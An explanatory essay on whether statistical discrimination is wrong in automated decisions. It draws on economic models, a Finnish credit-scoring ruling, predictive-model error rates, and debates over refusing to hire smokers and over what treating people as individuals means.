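# Statistical discrimination: whether judging people by group averages is wrong in automated decisions

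## What statistical discrimination is and why decision-makers use it

Statistical discrimination means treating a person differently because of a generalisation about their group that is used to predict something about them. Examples include an insurer charging young drivers more and an employer passing over young women because it believes they are more likely to leave. Economists developed the idea in the early 1970s to explain how employers with no dislike of any group might still hire or pay its members differently. Calling a practice statistical discrimination does not imply that it is wrong. The practice matters more now that lenders, employers and public bodies use statistical models to make such predictions, because those models rely entirely on past outcomes for people with similar features.

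A Finnish credit decision is a plain example of statistical discrimination. In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he had no payment defaults on record. The company did not ask about his income and relied on a score that an outside supplier had calculated from his age, sex, first language and place of residence. The supplier's system worked out what percentage of each population group had a poor credit history and awarded points accordingly. He got fewer points for being a man, because men default more often than women, and fewer for speaking Finnish rather than Swedish. A woman or a Swedish speaker with otherwise identical details would have got the loan. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and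 Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice, under threat of a 100,000-euro fine.

When the lender made its decision, it could not know whether this man would repay. Checking his income, debts and employment would have helped a good deal, but such checks take time and money. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, point out that this sort of credit is tied to a single online purchase, which makes detailed checks difficult or even impossible. Group averages cost almost nothing to use. The company defended its method on economic grounds. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman said that other creditors appeared to use similar scoring, in a statement on the website of Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. Eight years after the ruling, FIN-FSA (2026), the Finnish financial supervisor, still found lenders that had not checked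 their scoring criteria against equality law.

### Dislike, mistakes and statistics

The older economic account of discrimination attributes it to dislike. Gary Becker argued in 1957 that some employers have a "taste for discrimination," meaning they will give up profit to avoid dealing with members of a certain group. This account has trouble explaining why discrimination lasts, because employers with less of this taste make more money and should eventually drive the others out of business.

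In *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), Edmund Phelps described a "liberal" employer who has no distaste for Black or female workers and simply wants the best staff. He compared this employer to a traveller in a strange town who, as a rule, never dines at the hotel. The traveller will sometimes miss a better dinner there, but the rule is still rational if finding out about each restaurant takes enough time or money and the hotel is worse at least half the time. Competition does not put such an employer at a disadvantage, since the generalisation saves money. Phelps still thought the result harmful, even without malice, writing that "discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

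Perfect knowledge of each applicant would remove the motive for discrimination that Phelps describes, but not the one Becker describes. In practice, one person may have both motives, and an outsider who sees only the hiring figures will struggle to tell them apart.

A generalisation can also be false. A lender who wrongly believes that left-handed people default more often judges borrowers by their group without predicting defaults any better. Phelps allowed for this, because his employer need only *believe* that the groups differ, whether from experience or from prevailing opinion. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, instead assumed that employers estimate group averages correctly, because an employer who got them wrong would overpay one group and lose out to competitors. Whether real beliefs are that accurate is an empirical question. Accurate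 generalisations are harder to judge morally, since false ones do not even improve their users' predictions.

### The economists' model

Phelps's employer gives every applicant a test. Call the applicant's true skill *q* and the test score *y*. The score equals skill plus a random error, which averages out to zero over many applicants:

y = q + error

The employer sees the score and the applicant's group, and wants to know the skill. A high score may come from high skill or from a lucky day. How far to trust it depends on the reliability of the test, *g*, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill:

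g = variance of skill ÷ (variance of skill + variance of error)

A test with g = 1 is perfect, and a test with g = 0 is pure noise. If skill and error both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the best estimate of the applicant's skill, as Aigner and Cain write it out, is a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − g) × group mean + g × test score

Suppose Ida and Karl both score 70, but the mean skill is 50 in Ida's group and 60 in Karl's.

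| Reliability (g) | Estimate for Ida | Estimate for Karl | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 68 | 69 | 1 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

With an imperfect test, both estimates are below 70, because among people who score well above their group's average, good luck is more common than bad. Ida's estimate is lower than Karl's because a score of 70 is more unusual in her group. At g = 0.5, she would have to score 80 to get the estimate of 65 that Karl gets with a score of 70. If the employer hires anyone with an estimate of 63 or more, it hires Karl but not Ida.

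Averaging nine independent tests of the same quality would help her by raising g from 0.5 to 0.9, and both would then clear the bar. A one-point difference would remain, though, and it would still decide the outcome if the bar were 68.5. The group average gets less weight as the decision-maker learns more about the individual, but only a perfect test reduces that weight to zero. The Finnish scoring system was close to the top row of the table because it combined several group averages and did not measure the man's own finances.

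The estimates are accurate in the sense that, at g = 0.5, the people in Ida's group who score 70 do have an average skill of 60. But people whose true skill is 70 will score 70 on average, whichever group they belong to, and the employer will then rate those in Ida's group at 60 on average and those in Karl's group at 65. Equally able people are therefore treated differently because of their group. Aigner and Cain derived this result and did not count it as discrimination between groups, so long as each group's average pay is in proportion to its average productivity. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, likewise reserve the phrase "economic discrimination" for cases where workers with the same expected productivity get different pay.

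Statistical discrimination can occur even when two groups have the same average. Suppose both have a mean of 60, but the test has a reliability of 0.9 for Karl's group and 0.5 for Ida's. A score of 80 gives Karl an estimate of 78 and Ida an estimate of 70. If they both score 40, Karl's estimate is 42 and Ida's is 50. Aigner and Cain thought a difference in this direction was realistic, noting that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, had predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. Average pay is still equal across the groups, because low scorers in Ida's group gain as much as high scorers lose. But the groups can fare differently when jobs are scarce. Fang and Moro describe a 1996 model by the economists Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch in which employers fill a few posts from a large pool. The highest estimates come mostly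 from the group that employers can assess more accurately, and as the number of candidates per post grows, the chance that this group fills every post approaches certainty.

Phelps took the differences between groups as given, while Kenneth Arrow's 1973 paper modeled how they could arise. In Fang and Moro's account, Arrow's employers can see a worker's race for free but must pay to find out whether the worker is skilled, and they start with a belief about what share of each group is skilled. Workers decide whether to pay for training. Suppose a skilled worker produces 100 and a check costs 10. If half of a group has trained, an employer checks two people for every skilled one, so it spends 20 per skilled worker and can afford a wage of 80. If only a quarter has trained, it spends 40 and can afford 60. The lower wage makes training worthwhile for fewer people, so the share of skilled workers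 can stay as low as the employer believed, even though the groups began identical.

### What a trained model does

Phelps's employer could find the right weights by recording each recruit's score and group, measuring later how good they turned out to be, and fitting a line through the results. With Ida's and Karl's original groups (means of 50 and 60) and g at 0.5, the fitted line would be 25 points plus half the test score, plus 5 points for anyone in Karl's group. Nobody has to program in the difference between the groups, because the 5 points come from fitting the line to the data.

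Training a predictive model is the same procedure with more features. A lender's developers collect records of past borrowers' features and whether they defaulted. Training produces a function that turns a new applicant's features into a predicted probability of default, and in the simplest set-up that Sargeant and Magnusson describe, the lender approves everyone whose probability is below a chosen threshold. A prediction of 8 per cent for an applicant means roughly that 8 in 100 past borrowers with features like hers defaulted. The lender is still judging her as a member of a group, but the group has a longer description: 31 years old, renting, two years in the same job, one late payment. Her income and her late payment are facts about her, but they support a prediction only because of what other people with that income or that record went on to do.

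Such predictions can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a person wrongly predicted to have the outcome, such as a borrower whom the lender refuses but who would have repaid. A *false negative* is a person wrongly predicted not to have it, such as a borrower who gets the loan and then defaults. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In an example from *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022), a risk score with a threshold of 60 per cent wrongly flags 9.6 per cent of the people who will not have the outcome and misses about a third of those who will.

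As with Ida and Karl, the strength of a yes-or-no flag as evidence depends on the *base rate*, the share of a group that has the outcome. Among 1,000 people of whom 10 per cent will default, a score with Charpentier's error rates flags about 66 of the 100 future defaulters and about 86 of the 900 others, so most of the people it flags would have repaid. Among 1,000 people of whom 30 per cent will default, it flags about 199 of the 300 future defaulters and 67 of the 700 others, so about three-quarters of the people it flags would default. The score has the same error rates in both groups, but a flag is much stronger evidence of default in the second.

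### What an extra feature adds

Adding an informative attribute cannot worsen the best achievable prediction, because a decision-maker can always ignore the attribute and use the best rule that was available without it. The gain from using the attribute, in accuracy or in money, is called *predictive utility*.

The gain can be large or trivial, depending on what else the decision-maker knows. Suppose the earlier groups with means of 50 and 60 are equal in size, and skill has a variance of 100 within each. With a test of reliability 0.5, the best straight-line rule that ignores the group has an average squared error of 55.6, and knowing the group cuts this by a tenth, to 50. With a reliability of 0.9, the error falls by only about 2 per cent, from 10.2 to 10, so an employer with good individual information gives up little accuracy by ignoring the group.

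The attribute need not cause the outcome. It may be a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about another one. Pappadà and Pauli (2022), in *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms*, imagine a lender that knows its applicants' race but not their education. Because education affects repayment and is correlated with race, a model trained on the lender's records will give weight to race. Race is a *sensitive attribute*, a feature such as sex, religion or disability whose use in decisions raises special moral concern. A seemingly neutral feature may also be a proxy for race. Until September 2017 the American lender Earnest Operations scored applicants for student-loan refinancing partly by the average default rate of the college they had attended. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in its *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled the state's case against the company,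 that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denied the allegations.

The guarantee about extra features holds only for the best achievable prediction, but a real lender has to estimate its model from a finite sample. If only four past borrowers spoke a certain language and two of them defaulted, the trained model may heavily penalize speakers of that language because of a coincidence. Each added feature increases this risk by dividing the borrowers into smaller groups. The training data may also describe people who differ from the lender's current applicants. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a bank whose data are out of date or come from another country. They also note that removing protected attributes may reduce a model's accuracy, so neither adding nor removing a sensitive attribute is sure to improve a given model. To find out whether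 it does, the developer has to test the model on borrowers whose records were not used to train it.

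## The claim that judging people by their group is always wrong, and the smoking objection

Some objections to statistical discrimination apply whatever the group. Suppose border officers search travellers from Muslim-majority countries more thoroughly because of a generalisation about terrorism, or an employer rejects a smoker because smokers are less productive on average. In both cases a person bears a burden because of how other people behave, and nobody has considered that person's own merits. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, uses these cases to introduce a popular account of what makes statistical discrimination wrong, before turning to its critics. The account comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

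1. Predicting something about a person from their membership of a group fails to treat that person as an individual.
2. Failing to treat a person as an individual is always wrong.
3. Therefore statistical discrimination is always wrong.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion, even where the generalisation is true and the decision-maker has nothing against the group. Much of the general objection's appeal for automated decisions is that it does not depend on anyone having a bad attitude. Rival accounts trace the wrong of discrimination to hostility or disrespect in the decision-maker's mind. A credit model has no mind, so on those accounts its outputs are wrongful discrimination only in special cases, such as when its developers build in a bias on purpose or negligently overlook one. If the general objection is sound, it supports a *blanket ban*, meaning a prohibition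 on generalising from membership of any group.

### Why the objection condemns every predictive model

Binns describes algorithmic decision-making as "generalisation on steroids." A deterministic model gives the same output to any two people with the same inputs. Suppose two women fit the earlier description of a borrower aged 31 with one late payment. One paid late because her bank made a mistake, the other because she had run out of money. If the model's inputs do not include the reason for a late payment, both women get the same predicted risk of default, say 8 per cent. If the lender added the reason as an input, their predictions would differ, but the lender would still be judging each woman as a member of a group, though a smaller one.

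Adding randomness would not help, since a lender that gave both women a 92 per cent chance of approval would still be treating them alike based on other people's records. Replacing the model with a person would not help either, because an experienced loan officer distrusts a late payment because of earlier borrowers who paid late and then defaulted. A blanket ban on judging people by their group would therefore extend beyond software to any bank that asks about income and any doctor who offers a scan only to older patients.

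Giving identical applications identical answers is usually right, so the objection to judging people by their group must be about the facts that the decision-maker leaves out. But every decision leaves out some facts, and some leave out far more than others. If judging people by their group is always wrong, all of these decisions are wrong, regardless of how much they leave out.

### Binns's reply

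Binns draws on several philosophers and legal scholars who deny that wrongful discrimination is essentially a failure to treat people as individuals. They argue, among other things, that this objection covers too much. In Binns's example, an employer reads evidence, assumed to be sound, that smokers are generally less hard-working than non-smokers. The employer then rejects a smoker and hires a less qualified non-smoker whom it expects to be more productive. Under the general objection, this is wrong for the same reason as rejecting a Black applicant because of statistics about race. Yet judging people by race, gender or religion readily raises concerns about discrimination, while judging them by whether they smoke does not obviously do so. If the two cases differ morally, the wrong in the racial case must have something to do with the particular group, since both employers generalise.

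The other complaint, from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, is that decisions that seem to consider the individual also rely on generalisations. Suppose the employer stops asking about smoking and gives applicants a test that predicts productivity better. It still has to generalise from test scores to job performance. Unless the test is perfect, some people who score badly would have been productive, and they lose the job because of how other people with similar scores turned out. Phelps's employer, with its imperfect test, was in the same position. Schauer also discusses pit bulls, whose owners often argue that the law should judge each dog by its own conduct. A city could test every dog on a child-sized doll, at considerable expense, but it would still be assuming that dogs that attack dolls are more likely to attack children.

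On this view, the objection may be to generalising too crudely rather than to generalising at all. If the border agency or the employer found better predictors, fewer innocent tourists and hard-working smokers would suffer, and the charge of discrimination would be weaker. But better predictions usually cost more. Binns concludes that, if this criticism is correct, how permissible statistical discrimination is depends on who and how many people it misjudges, weighed against the cost of making it more accurate.

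Suppose 100 smokers apply to a firm and 60 of them would do the job well. A rule against hiring smokers would wrongly reject those 60. A test that passes 80 per cent of good workers and fails 80 per cent of poor ones would wrongly reject only 12 of them, though it would also let through 8 of the 40 poor workers. If the test costs 50 dollars per person, the firm pays 5,000 dollars to spare 48 people a wrongful rejection, or about 104 dollars each. That is little compared with the loss of a job, so the rule against smokers looks hard to defend. If the test cost 20,000 dollars per person, sparing each of them would cost over 40,000 dollars, and the firm would have a better case for the rule.

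Binns still allows that automated decisions may be wrong, but looks for the possible wrongs in ideals of equality instead. The paper's two replies can conflict. The smoking example suggests that the choice of group matters, whereas Schauer's argument suggests that precision matters, and a racial generalisation could be more precise than one about smokers. Binns leaves room for both in the conclusion by asking *who* the decision-maker misjudges as well as how many, but does not say how much weight the "who" should get. Without that weight, an employer cannot use the comparison to decide whether misjudging 48 smokers is as serious as misjudging 48 people because of their race.

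### Whether all evidence is alike

A critic of Schauer might say that a test or qualification, unlike a group statistic, is direct evidence about the applicant. Scholes (2014), in *You Are Not Worth the Risk*, develops this answer with a case close to Binns's. An employer has twelve good candidates for five interviews, notices that two of them smoke, and drops those two because of research on smokers' productivity. Scholes contrasts this with an employer who asks for an engineering degree. People with the degree do perform better on average in engineering jobs, but the degree is also direct evidence of what this applicant can do. Smokers' lower average productivity does not show what any one smoker has done or could do. Even an employer who asks for a degree in any subject learns something about each graduate, such as that they are literate and can finish a long undertaking. Scholes does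 not count asking for a qualification as statistical discrimination when the law requires it, as it does for lawyers.

The difference she describes is real, but the general objection still fails. The employer's step from "she completed an engineering degree" to "she will be a good engineer" still relies on how other graduates have performed, and some have performed badly. Ten years of smoking are also a fact about one person's life. The degree is better evidence because earning it involved work similar to the job. An objection based on that difference would apply only to predictions from features that have little to do with the task, so a lender could still use income and payment history. Scholes herself concludes only that screening out smokers, short people or residents of certain neighbourhoods gives reason for moral concern, and she expressly does not claim that it is wrong overall.

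### What the smoking case refutes

If rejecting the smoker is permissible, the general objection's conclusion is false, and so is at least one of its premises, though the example does not show which. One could deny the first premise by adopting a less demanding idea of treating someone as an individual, as several philosophers do. Or one could accept that the employer fails to treat the smoker as an individual but deny the second premise, that this is always wrong.

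"Always wrong" can also mean two things. It can mean wrong all things considered, so that nobody should ever do it, or wrong to some degree, so that there is always a reason against doing it, which a good enough reason can outweigh. Breaking a promise to meet a friend is wrong in the second sense. Someone who breaks the promise to help at a car accident does the right thing but still owes the friend an apology.

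The smoking case refutes the stronger claim for any reader who thinks the employer may reject the smoker, since one permissible case of generalising is enough. To refute the weaker claim, the reader would have to think that the smoker has no complaint at all, not even one that the employer's interests outweigh. Binns's observation that "smoker" does not obviously raise a discrimination concern does not show this, because people can easily overlook a mild wrong and may hesitate to call something discrimination while still thinking it a little unfair.

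Writers on smoking do hold views with this structure. Voigt (2012), in *Nonsmoker and ‘Nonnicotine’ Hiring Policies*, argues that refusing to hire smokers is unfair to poorer applicants, but that large enough public health benefits could outweigh the unfairness. She compares tobacco taxes, which many countries keep high despite the worry that they burden the poor most. She does not think the hiring policies deliver large enough benefits. Her objection concerns the effect on poorer applicants rather than generalising as such, but someone who objected to generalising itself could reason the same way.

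On the stronger reading, a lender has to stop using its predictive model. On the weaker reading, the lender does some wrong to every applicant it scores, but may continue if the gains are large enough. In practice, this is close to Binns's comparison of errors and costs, except that the applicant has a complaint even when the lender uses the most accurate model anyone could afford.

The argument does not count against an attribute-specific ban, which prohibits generalising only from certain listed attributes. Generalising from race can be wrong even if not all generalising is, and the smoking example in fact relies on that contrast. Schauer himself opposes generalising by sex even where the statistics are sound. In *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Wilfried Hinsch likewise holds that statistical profiling is not wrongful in itself, but that reasons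 of fairness or justice can make even a correct profile unacceptable. Human rights law takes the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that its core documents do not define discrimination but give open-ended lists of prohibited grounds. The smoking case does, however, rule out defending such lists on the ground that all generalising is wrong. Someone who wants to ban predictions from race or religion but allow predictions from smoking needs a reason that applies to the listed attributes in particular, for instance that people choose to smoke but do not choose their race.

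### The dispute over hiring smokers

The example depends on readers being untroubled by the smoker's rejection, but many people in the United States are troubled by it. Employers there have refused to hire smokers for at least a century. *An Ethical Analysis of Nicotine Non-Hiring Practices* (Joshi, 2025) lists Thomas Edison and Henry Ford among the early ones. The World Health Organization adopted such a policy in 2005, and the Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital group in Ohio, followed in 2007. By 2013, the University of Pennsylvania Health System, Union Pacific Railroad and Alaska Airlines also had such policies, according to WBUR's *When Businesses Refuse To Hire Smokers* (2013).

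That spring the *New England Journal of Medicine* published articles on both sides. Asch, Muller and Volpp (2013), in *Conflicts and Compromises in Not Hiring Smokers*, argued that the policies may save lives, directly and by changing social norms, where other measures had not done enough. Harald Schmidt, Kristin Voigt and Ezekiel Emanuel argued that the policies are unethical because they fail to care for people, burden groups that are already disadvantaged and pre-empt better ways of helping smokers to quit. According to a summary by the Commonwealth Fund, they also observed that cancer, pregnancy and risky sports raise health-care costs too, yet employers do not single out candidates for those reasons.

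Much of this dispute concerns hospitals that want their staff to set an example or want to push smokers to quit, rather than to predict how well an applicant will work. Voigt finds the role-model argument weak even for nurses who advise patients on quitting, since some smokers report that former smokers give more credible advice than people who never smoked. It is weaker still for kitchen staff. Joshi found no convincing data that the policies reduce smoking. Supporters had pointed out that smoking in the Cleveland Clinic's home county fell from 20.7 to 15 per cent between 2005 and 2009, while Ohio's rate fell only from 22.4 to 20.3 per cent. That gap has since closed, although the clinic has kept its policy.

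The predictive case, which is the one relevant to Binns's example, has some support. Joshi cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which smokers missed 2.74 more working days a year than non-smokers, and an estimate that each smoker costs a private American employer about 5,800 dollars a year more. About 2,000 dollars of that is extra health care, and most of the rest comes from absence, smoking breaks and lower productivity. Joshi thinks employers have a better claim to consider the costs tied to job performance than the health-care costs, because society has largely rejected the idea that people must pay for their own illnesses. These figures are averages, though, and a gap of less than three days a year gives an employer very little information about any one applicant, especially if a former employer could supply the applicant's attendance record.

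Some employers also misjudge who belongs to the group. Several hospitals test applicants for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Voigt explains that the test cannot distinguish smokers from people who use nicotine patches to quit, or from people who breathe a relative's smoke at home. An applicant who doesn't smoke can therefore lose a job because of a generalisation about smokers. The World Health Organization has a gentler policy. The organization asks applicants whether they smoke and whether they would continue if hired, and turns away only those who answer yes to both.

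According to Scholes, a smoker who knows about such a rule can give up a private activity, lie and risk dismissal later, tell the truth and lose his chance at the job, or refuse to answer and lose it anyway. She worries that employers gain control over parts of people's lives that have nothing to do with work. This complaint does not depend on how accurate the generalisation is, and a better test of productivity would fully resolve it.

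News coverage gives a rough idea of how common these reactions are. *Smoking or My Job?*, a study of American news items about the policies, found that 61.2 per cent mentioned the objection that the policy was discriminatory, punitive or a violation of rights. More than a third included the worry that employers would go on to reject people who were overweight or drank alcohol. The first figure does not separate discrimination from the other complaints, and reporting an objection is not the same as sharing it. News stories with a clear slant were more often favourable to the policies than hostile, though most opinion pieces were hostile. Still, the coverage casts some doubt on the claim that "smoker" does not obviously raise a discrimination concern.

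### State laws that protect smokers

American legislatures have gone further than the commentators. No federal law forbids or expressly permits refusing to hire smokers. Patel and Schmidt (2017), in *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?*, reviewed every state's law as of January 2015 and found that 29 states and the District of Columbia gave smokers some protection at work. Joshi gives the same count ten years later. Seventeen of those states and the District use the word "discrimination" in their statutes, and many of the statutes also rest on privacy. Kentucky forbids employers to disadvantage anyone because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, age over forty or disability, or because the person "is a smoker or nonsmoker," as long as the person follows the workplace smoking policy.

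Most of the laws have exceptions, and only seven states cover all employees. Others let employers turn away smokers for jobs that require fitness, such as firefighting, or when smoking conflicts with the purpose of a non-profit, such as a cancer charity.

These laws are weaker evidence of moral conviction than they might seem from their number. Legislatures passed nearly all of them in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and Patel and Schmidt trace many to lobbying by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), sometimes in cooperation with the tobacco industry. The cigarette maker Philip Morris gave the ACLU a grant of $75,000 a year for three years for its work on workplace civil liberties, and the sponsor of New Hampshire's law said that a Philip Morris lobbyist had brought the bill forward. Kentucky, which has one of these laws, is a leading tobacco-growing state.

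Patel and Schmidt want every state to bar employers from refusing to hire smokers, but they reject the argument from discrimination. They write that nobody is born a smoker and that smoking, unlike race or religion, imposes real costs on employers. They argue instead that refusing to hire smokers undermines fair equality of opportunity, because it most affects the people who most need work. In the data they cite, about 45 per cent of unemployed people smoked, compared with 28 per cent of full-time workers. Most smokers also cannot simply stop. About 69 per cent want to quit, but only 3 to 5 per cent of first attempts without help succeed.

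### The surcharge in health insurance

American law treats the same generalisation differently in health insurance. The section on premiums in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* lets insurers in the individual and small-group markets vary the price of a plan only by whether it covers an individual or a family, area, age (by up to 3 to 1 among adults) and tobacco use (by up to 1.5 to 1). This rules out sex and medical history. Before the Affordable Care Act introduced these limits, insurers in most states considered applicants' health status and history, according to the Kansas Health Institute's *States Vary on Higher Premiums Paid by Tobacco Users Under the ACA*. Because the statute lists the factors insurers may use, rather than the ones they may not, as lists of protected characteristics do, an insurer that found a new and accurate predictor of medical costs could not use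 it to set prices.

The surcharge can increase what a smoker pays by more than the ratio suggests. The Navigator Resource Guide's *I smoke cigarettes and I buy my own health insurance* explains that the tax credits that help people on lower incomes pay their premiums do not cover the surcharge. Suppose a plan costs 500 dollars a month and a customer gets a credit of 400. As a non-smoker, she pays 100. With the full surcharge, the plan costs 750 and the credit stays at 400, so she pays 350.

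States may set a lower limit or forbid the surcharge. As of mid-2026, according to the consumer guide *Are smokers unable to afford insurance under the ACA?*, eight states and the District of Columbia ban it in the whole individual market, and Virginia will join them in 2027. Arkansas caps it at 20 per cent, Colorado at 15 and Kentucky at 40. Some insurers choose not to charge it, and only 221,310 of about 16 million customers of the federal marketplace, or 1.4 per cent, paid it in 2024. Kentucky forbids employers to count smoking against an applicant but lets insurers add up to 40 per cent to the same person's premium. Scholes would see some sense in that, because insurers sell group pricing and customers knowingly accept it in exchange for protection. Employers have no need to treat applicants as bundles of risk, and work is a larger part of who people are.

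Employers that run their own health plans may also charge smokers more if they offer a way to avoid the surcharge. Bloomberg Government's *Smoker Class Actions Put Pressure on Employer Wellness Programs* reports that for workers with a nicotine addiction, this typically means completing a course to help them quit. Workers have sued over how employers apply the rule. Groom Law Group counts more than 80 cases, over 30 of them filed since January 2026. A main point of dispute is whether workers who complete the course should get back the surcharges they already paid that year. Another firm, McGuireWoods, lists appeals pending in four federal circuits.

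### Who smokes now

Cigarette smoking among American adults has fallen from 42 per cent in the mid-1960s to 9 per cent in 2025, as Stobbe (2026), in *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook*, reports from preliminary government data. The remaining smokers are far from a random sample of the population. Agaku (2026), in *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults*, breaks down the 2024 figures from a national survey of 32,629 adults:

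| Adults in 2024 | Share who smoke cigarettes |
|---|---|
| All | 9.9% |
| Family income below twice the poverty line | 15.8% |
| Two to four times the poverty line | 10.8% |
| Four times the poverty line or more | 5.6% |
| High-school equivalency certificate (GED) | 28.7% |
| High-school diploma | 13.8% |
| Bachelor's degree | 4.2% |
| Graduate school | 2.9% |

If job applicants resembled the adult population, a rule against smokers would exclude 158 of every 1,000 people in the lowest income band and 56 of every 1,000 in the highest. It would exclude people with an equivalency certificate about ten times as often as people who went to graduate school. People who report some disability or limitation are also more likely to smoke, at 12.1 per cent against 8.1 per cent of those who don't. But the rates for white and Black adults are almost the same, at 11.1 and 10.8 per cent, and the rates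 for Hispanic and Asian adults are lower. "Smoker" is therefore a proxy for little schooling and low income much more than for being in a racial minority. *Smoking, education level and excess premature deaths in the USA* found that the gap in smoking between people with more and less education widened between 1990 and 2024, especially among women.

### Whether another example would serve better

Smoking is a poor choice for an example meant to be innocuous. Smokers are disproportionately poor, most want to stop, and over half the states protect them at work. A reader who thinks the employer wrongs the smoker can reject Binns's first reply and still hold the general objection.

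The dispute also helps Binns in one respect. Critics of these policies appeal to poverty, addiction, privacy and stigma, which concern smokers in particular or the kind of rule that employers apply to them. They would not need these arguments if generalising were always wrong. Patel and Schmidt would even let fire services turn smokers away. The critics' objections fit the view that whether a generalisation is wrong depends on the group and the setting, which the smoking example was meant to establish.

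A better example would involve a plain generalisation, a real burden on the people it misjudges, and a group with no history of disadvantage. The other features Scholes discusses don't meet these conditions, since height differs by sex and neighbourhood often correlates with race and income. Ordinary insurance is a better example, but its customers, unlike rejected borrowers and job applicants, agree to group pricing when they buy a policy.

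Tax audits, which Schauer also discusses, are a better counterexample because they avoid the complications of the smoking case. A tax agency may look harder at people who claim a home office deduction because such claims are more often false. Most of these taxpayers may be honest, and an audit takes up their time and worries them because of what other claimants did. The agency is judging them by their group, yet hardly anyone thinks it must stop. This is enough to show that generalising is not always wrong all things considered.

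The audit case also counts somewhat against the weaker claim. Suppose the agency picked the same number of returns by lottery. Honest taxpayers would face the same letters and lost afternoons, but none could complain that the agency had judged them by their group. Someone who holds that generalising is always wrong to some degree must say that the home-office claimant suffers an additional wrong that the person picked by lottery does not. It is hard to think what that wrong might be. It would be easier if the agency had selected people by race, because being singled out yet again for one's race can be humiliating in a way that bad luck is not.

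## What it could mean to treat someone as an individual

In *Differences That Make a Difference*, a well-qualified young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children urges an employer, "Don't judge me by my group!" She probably isn't asking everyone to stop generalising, including tax agencies that generalise when choosing whom to audit. If "treating someone as an individual" means something narrower than never generalising, the employer might fail to do it even if the tax agency does not. Philosophers have proposed several narrower definitions.

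Three cases help to compare them. Two are familiar: the employer who turns down a smoker, and the border officer who searches a traveller because of his nationality. In the third, a lender refuses a woman a loan because of her score from a model with a thousand inputs, including her income, her payment history and the time of day at which she applied.

### Never judging by group membership

The strictest definition of treating people as individuals is never judging them by their group. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, finds this idea in a 1965 protest. Managers at Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, had told staff not to serve troublemakers, and the staff took this to mean anyone who looked gay. The Janus Society, an early gay rights group, handed out leaflets asking for attention to "the worth of an individual" and to how each person behaved. The complaint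 would stand even if gay customers had been rowdier on average, because the staff could have thrown out only the people who misbehaved.

Beeghly's main counterexample is a five-year-old who loses her mother in a crowded grocery store, sees someone in an official-looking uniform and expects this person to help her. She judges the stranger only by group membership, and any other employee would have done as well. But she harms nobody and shows no disrespect. If judging people by their group were always wrong, she would have done something wrong. Beeghly calls this the *problem of absurdity*. The strict definition leaves no difference between judging people by their group and doing so wrongfully.

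The child places no burden on the stranger, so someone could keep the strict definition and object only to generalisations that burden people. The tax audit counts against that version because it does burden honest taxpayers. On the strict definition, the employer, the border officer and the lender all fail to treat people as individuals, and so would anyone in their place who used better evidence.

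The US Supreme Court has also said that the Constitution and federal employment law require people to be treated as individuals. Shin (2016), in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons over Groups*, argues that this legal right covers only listed classifications such as race and sex. It cannot rule out all judgments based on groups, since nobody objects when a university rejects people who never finished high school or a singing group turns away people who are tone-deaf. Nor does it rule out every judgment based on an irrelevant group, since an employer with an irrational dislike of people who are six feet tall probably breaks no discrimination law. Shin concludes that the most plausible reason for listing certain classifications is persistent, unjust inequality between the groups they define, so on his reading the justification for the right depends on facts about those particular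 groups.

Beeghly also considers a revision based on Kant's rule that one may use people as a means but never *merely* as a means. Perhaps treating someone as an example of a type is acceptable as long as one stays open to seeing them as more than that. The child would pass this test, since she could easily learn more about the stranger. So would a border officer who opens the traveller's bag, finds only clothes and waves him through. An employer who makes no exceptions for any smoker would fail. The credit model also does badly, because what the applicant says can affect her score only by changing one of the inputs.

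Beeghly doubts that openness is enough. The staff at Dewey's might have been happy to get to know their gay customers somewhere else, but they still wronged those customers by turning them away. The traveller could make the same point, since an officer who changes his mind after the search can't undo it.

### Using all the information that is reasonably available

Beeghly quotes a less demanding definition that the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2011. On this definition, one person treats another as an individual if and only if the treatment is "informed by all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available" to the first person. The lost child meets this standard because she could not easily have found out more.

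Whether the employer passes depends on what else it could learn about the smoker. If her last employer would describe her attendance over the phone, rejecting her without calling fails to treat her as an individual. If she has just left school and has no work record, the same rejection may pass. The border officer fails if he looks only at the traveller's nationality and ignores a travel history on his screen, but passes if he considers the nationality together with the travel history and the ticket.

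That last result would disappoint many people who object to such searches. Taken literally, the definition requires the officer to count nationality if it carries any information, because the definition includes statistical evidence. A lender that knows an applicant's race but leaves it out on principle, even though it knows race would improve its prediction, would fail to treat her as an individual. Most people who make the complaint want lenders to leave race out. A defender of the definition could answer that race is not "relevant" in the intended sense, but would then need a separate reason for excluding race and not income.

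The model with a thousand inputs does well on this definition because it takes in more information than any loan officer could read. It fails only when it has no input for a relevant fact that is easy to find out, such as a bank error that explains a late payment. The Finnish lender that never asked about income looks much worse, though the cost of checking might excuse it. On this definition, the usual complaint about profiling applies to crude profiles and hardly at all to detailed ones. A lender might even have to buy and consult a record of where an applicant shops and what she reads, if the record were cheap and predicted repayment.

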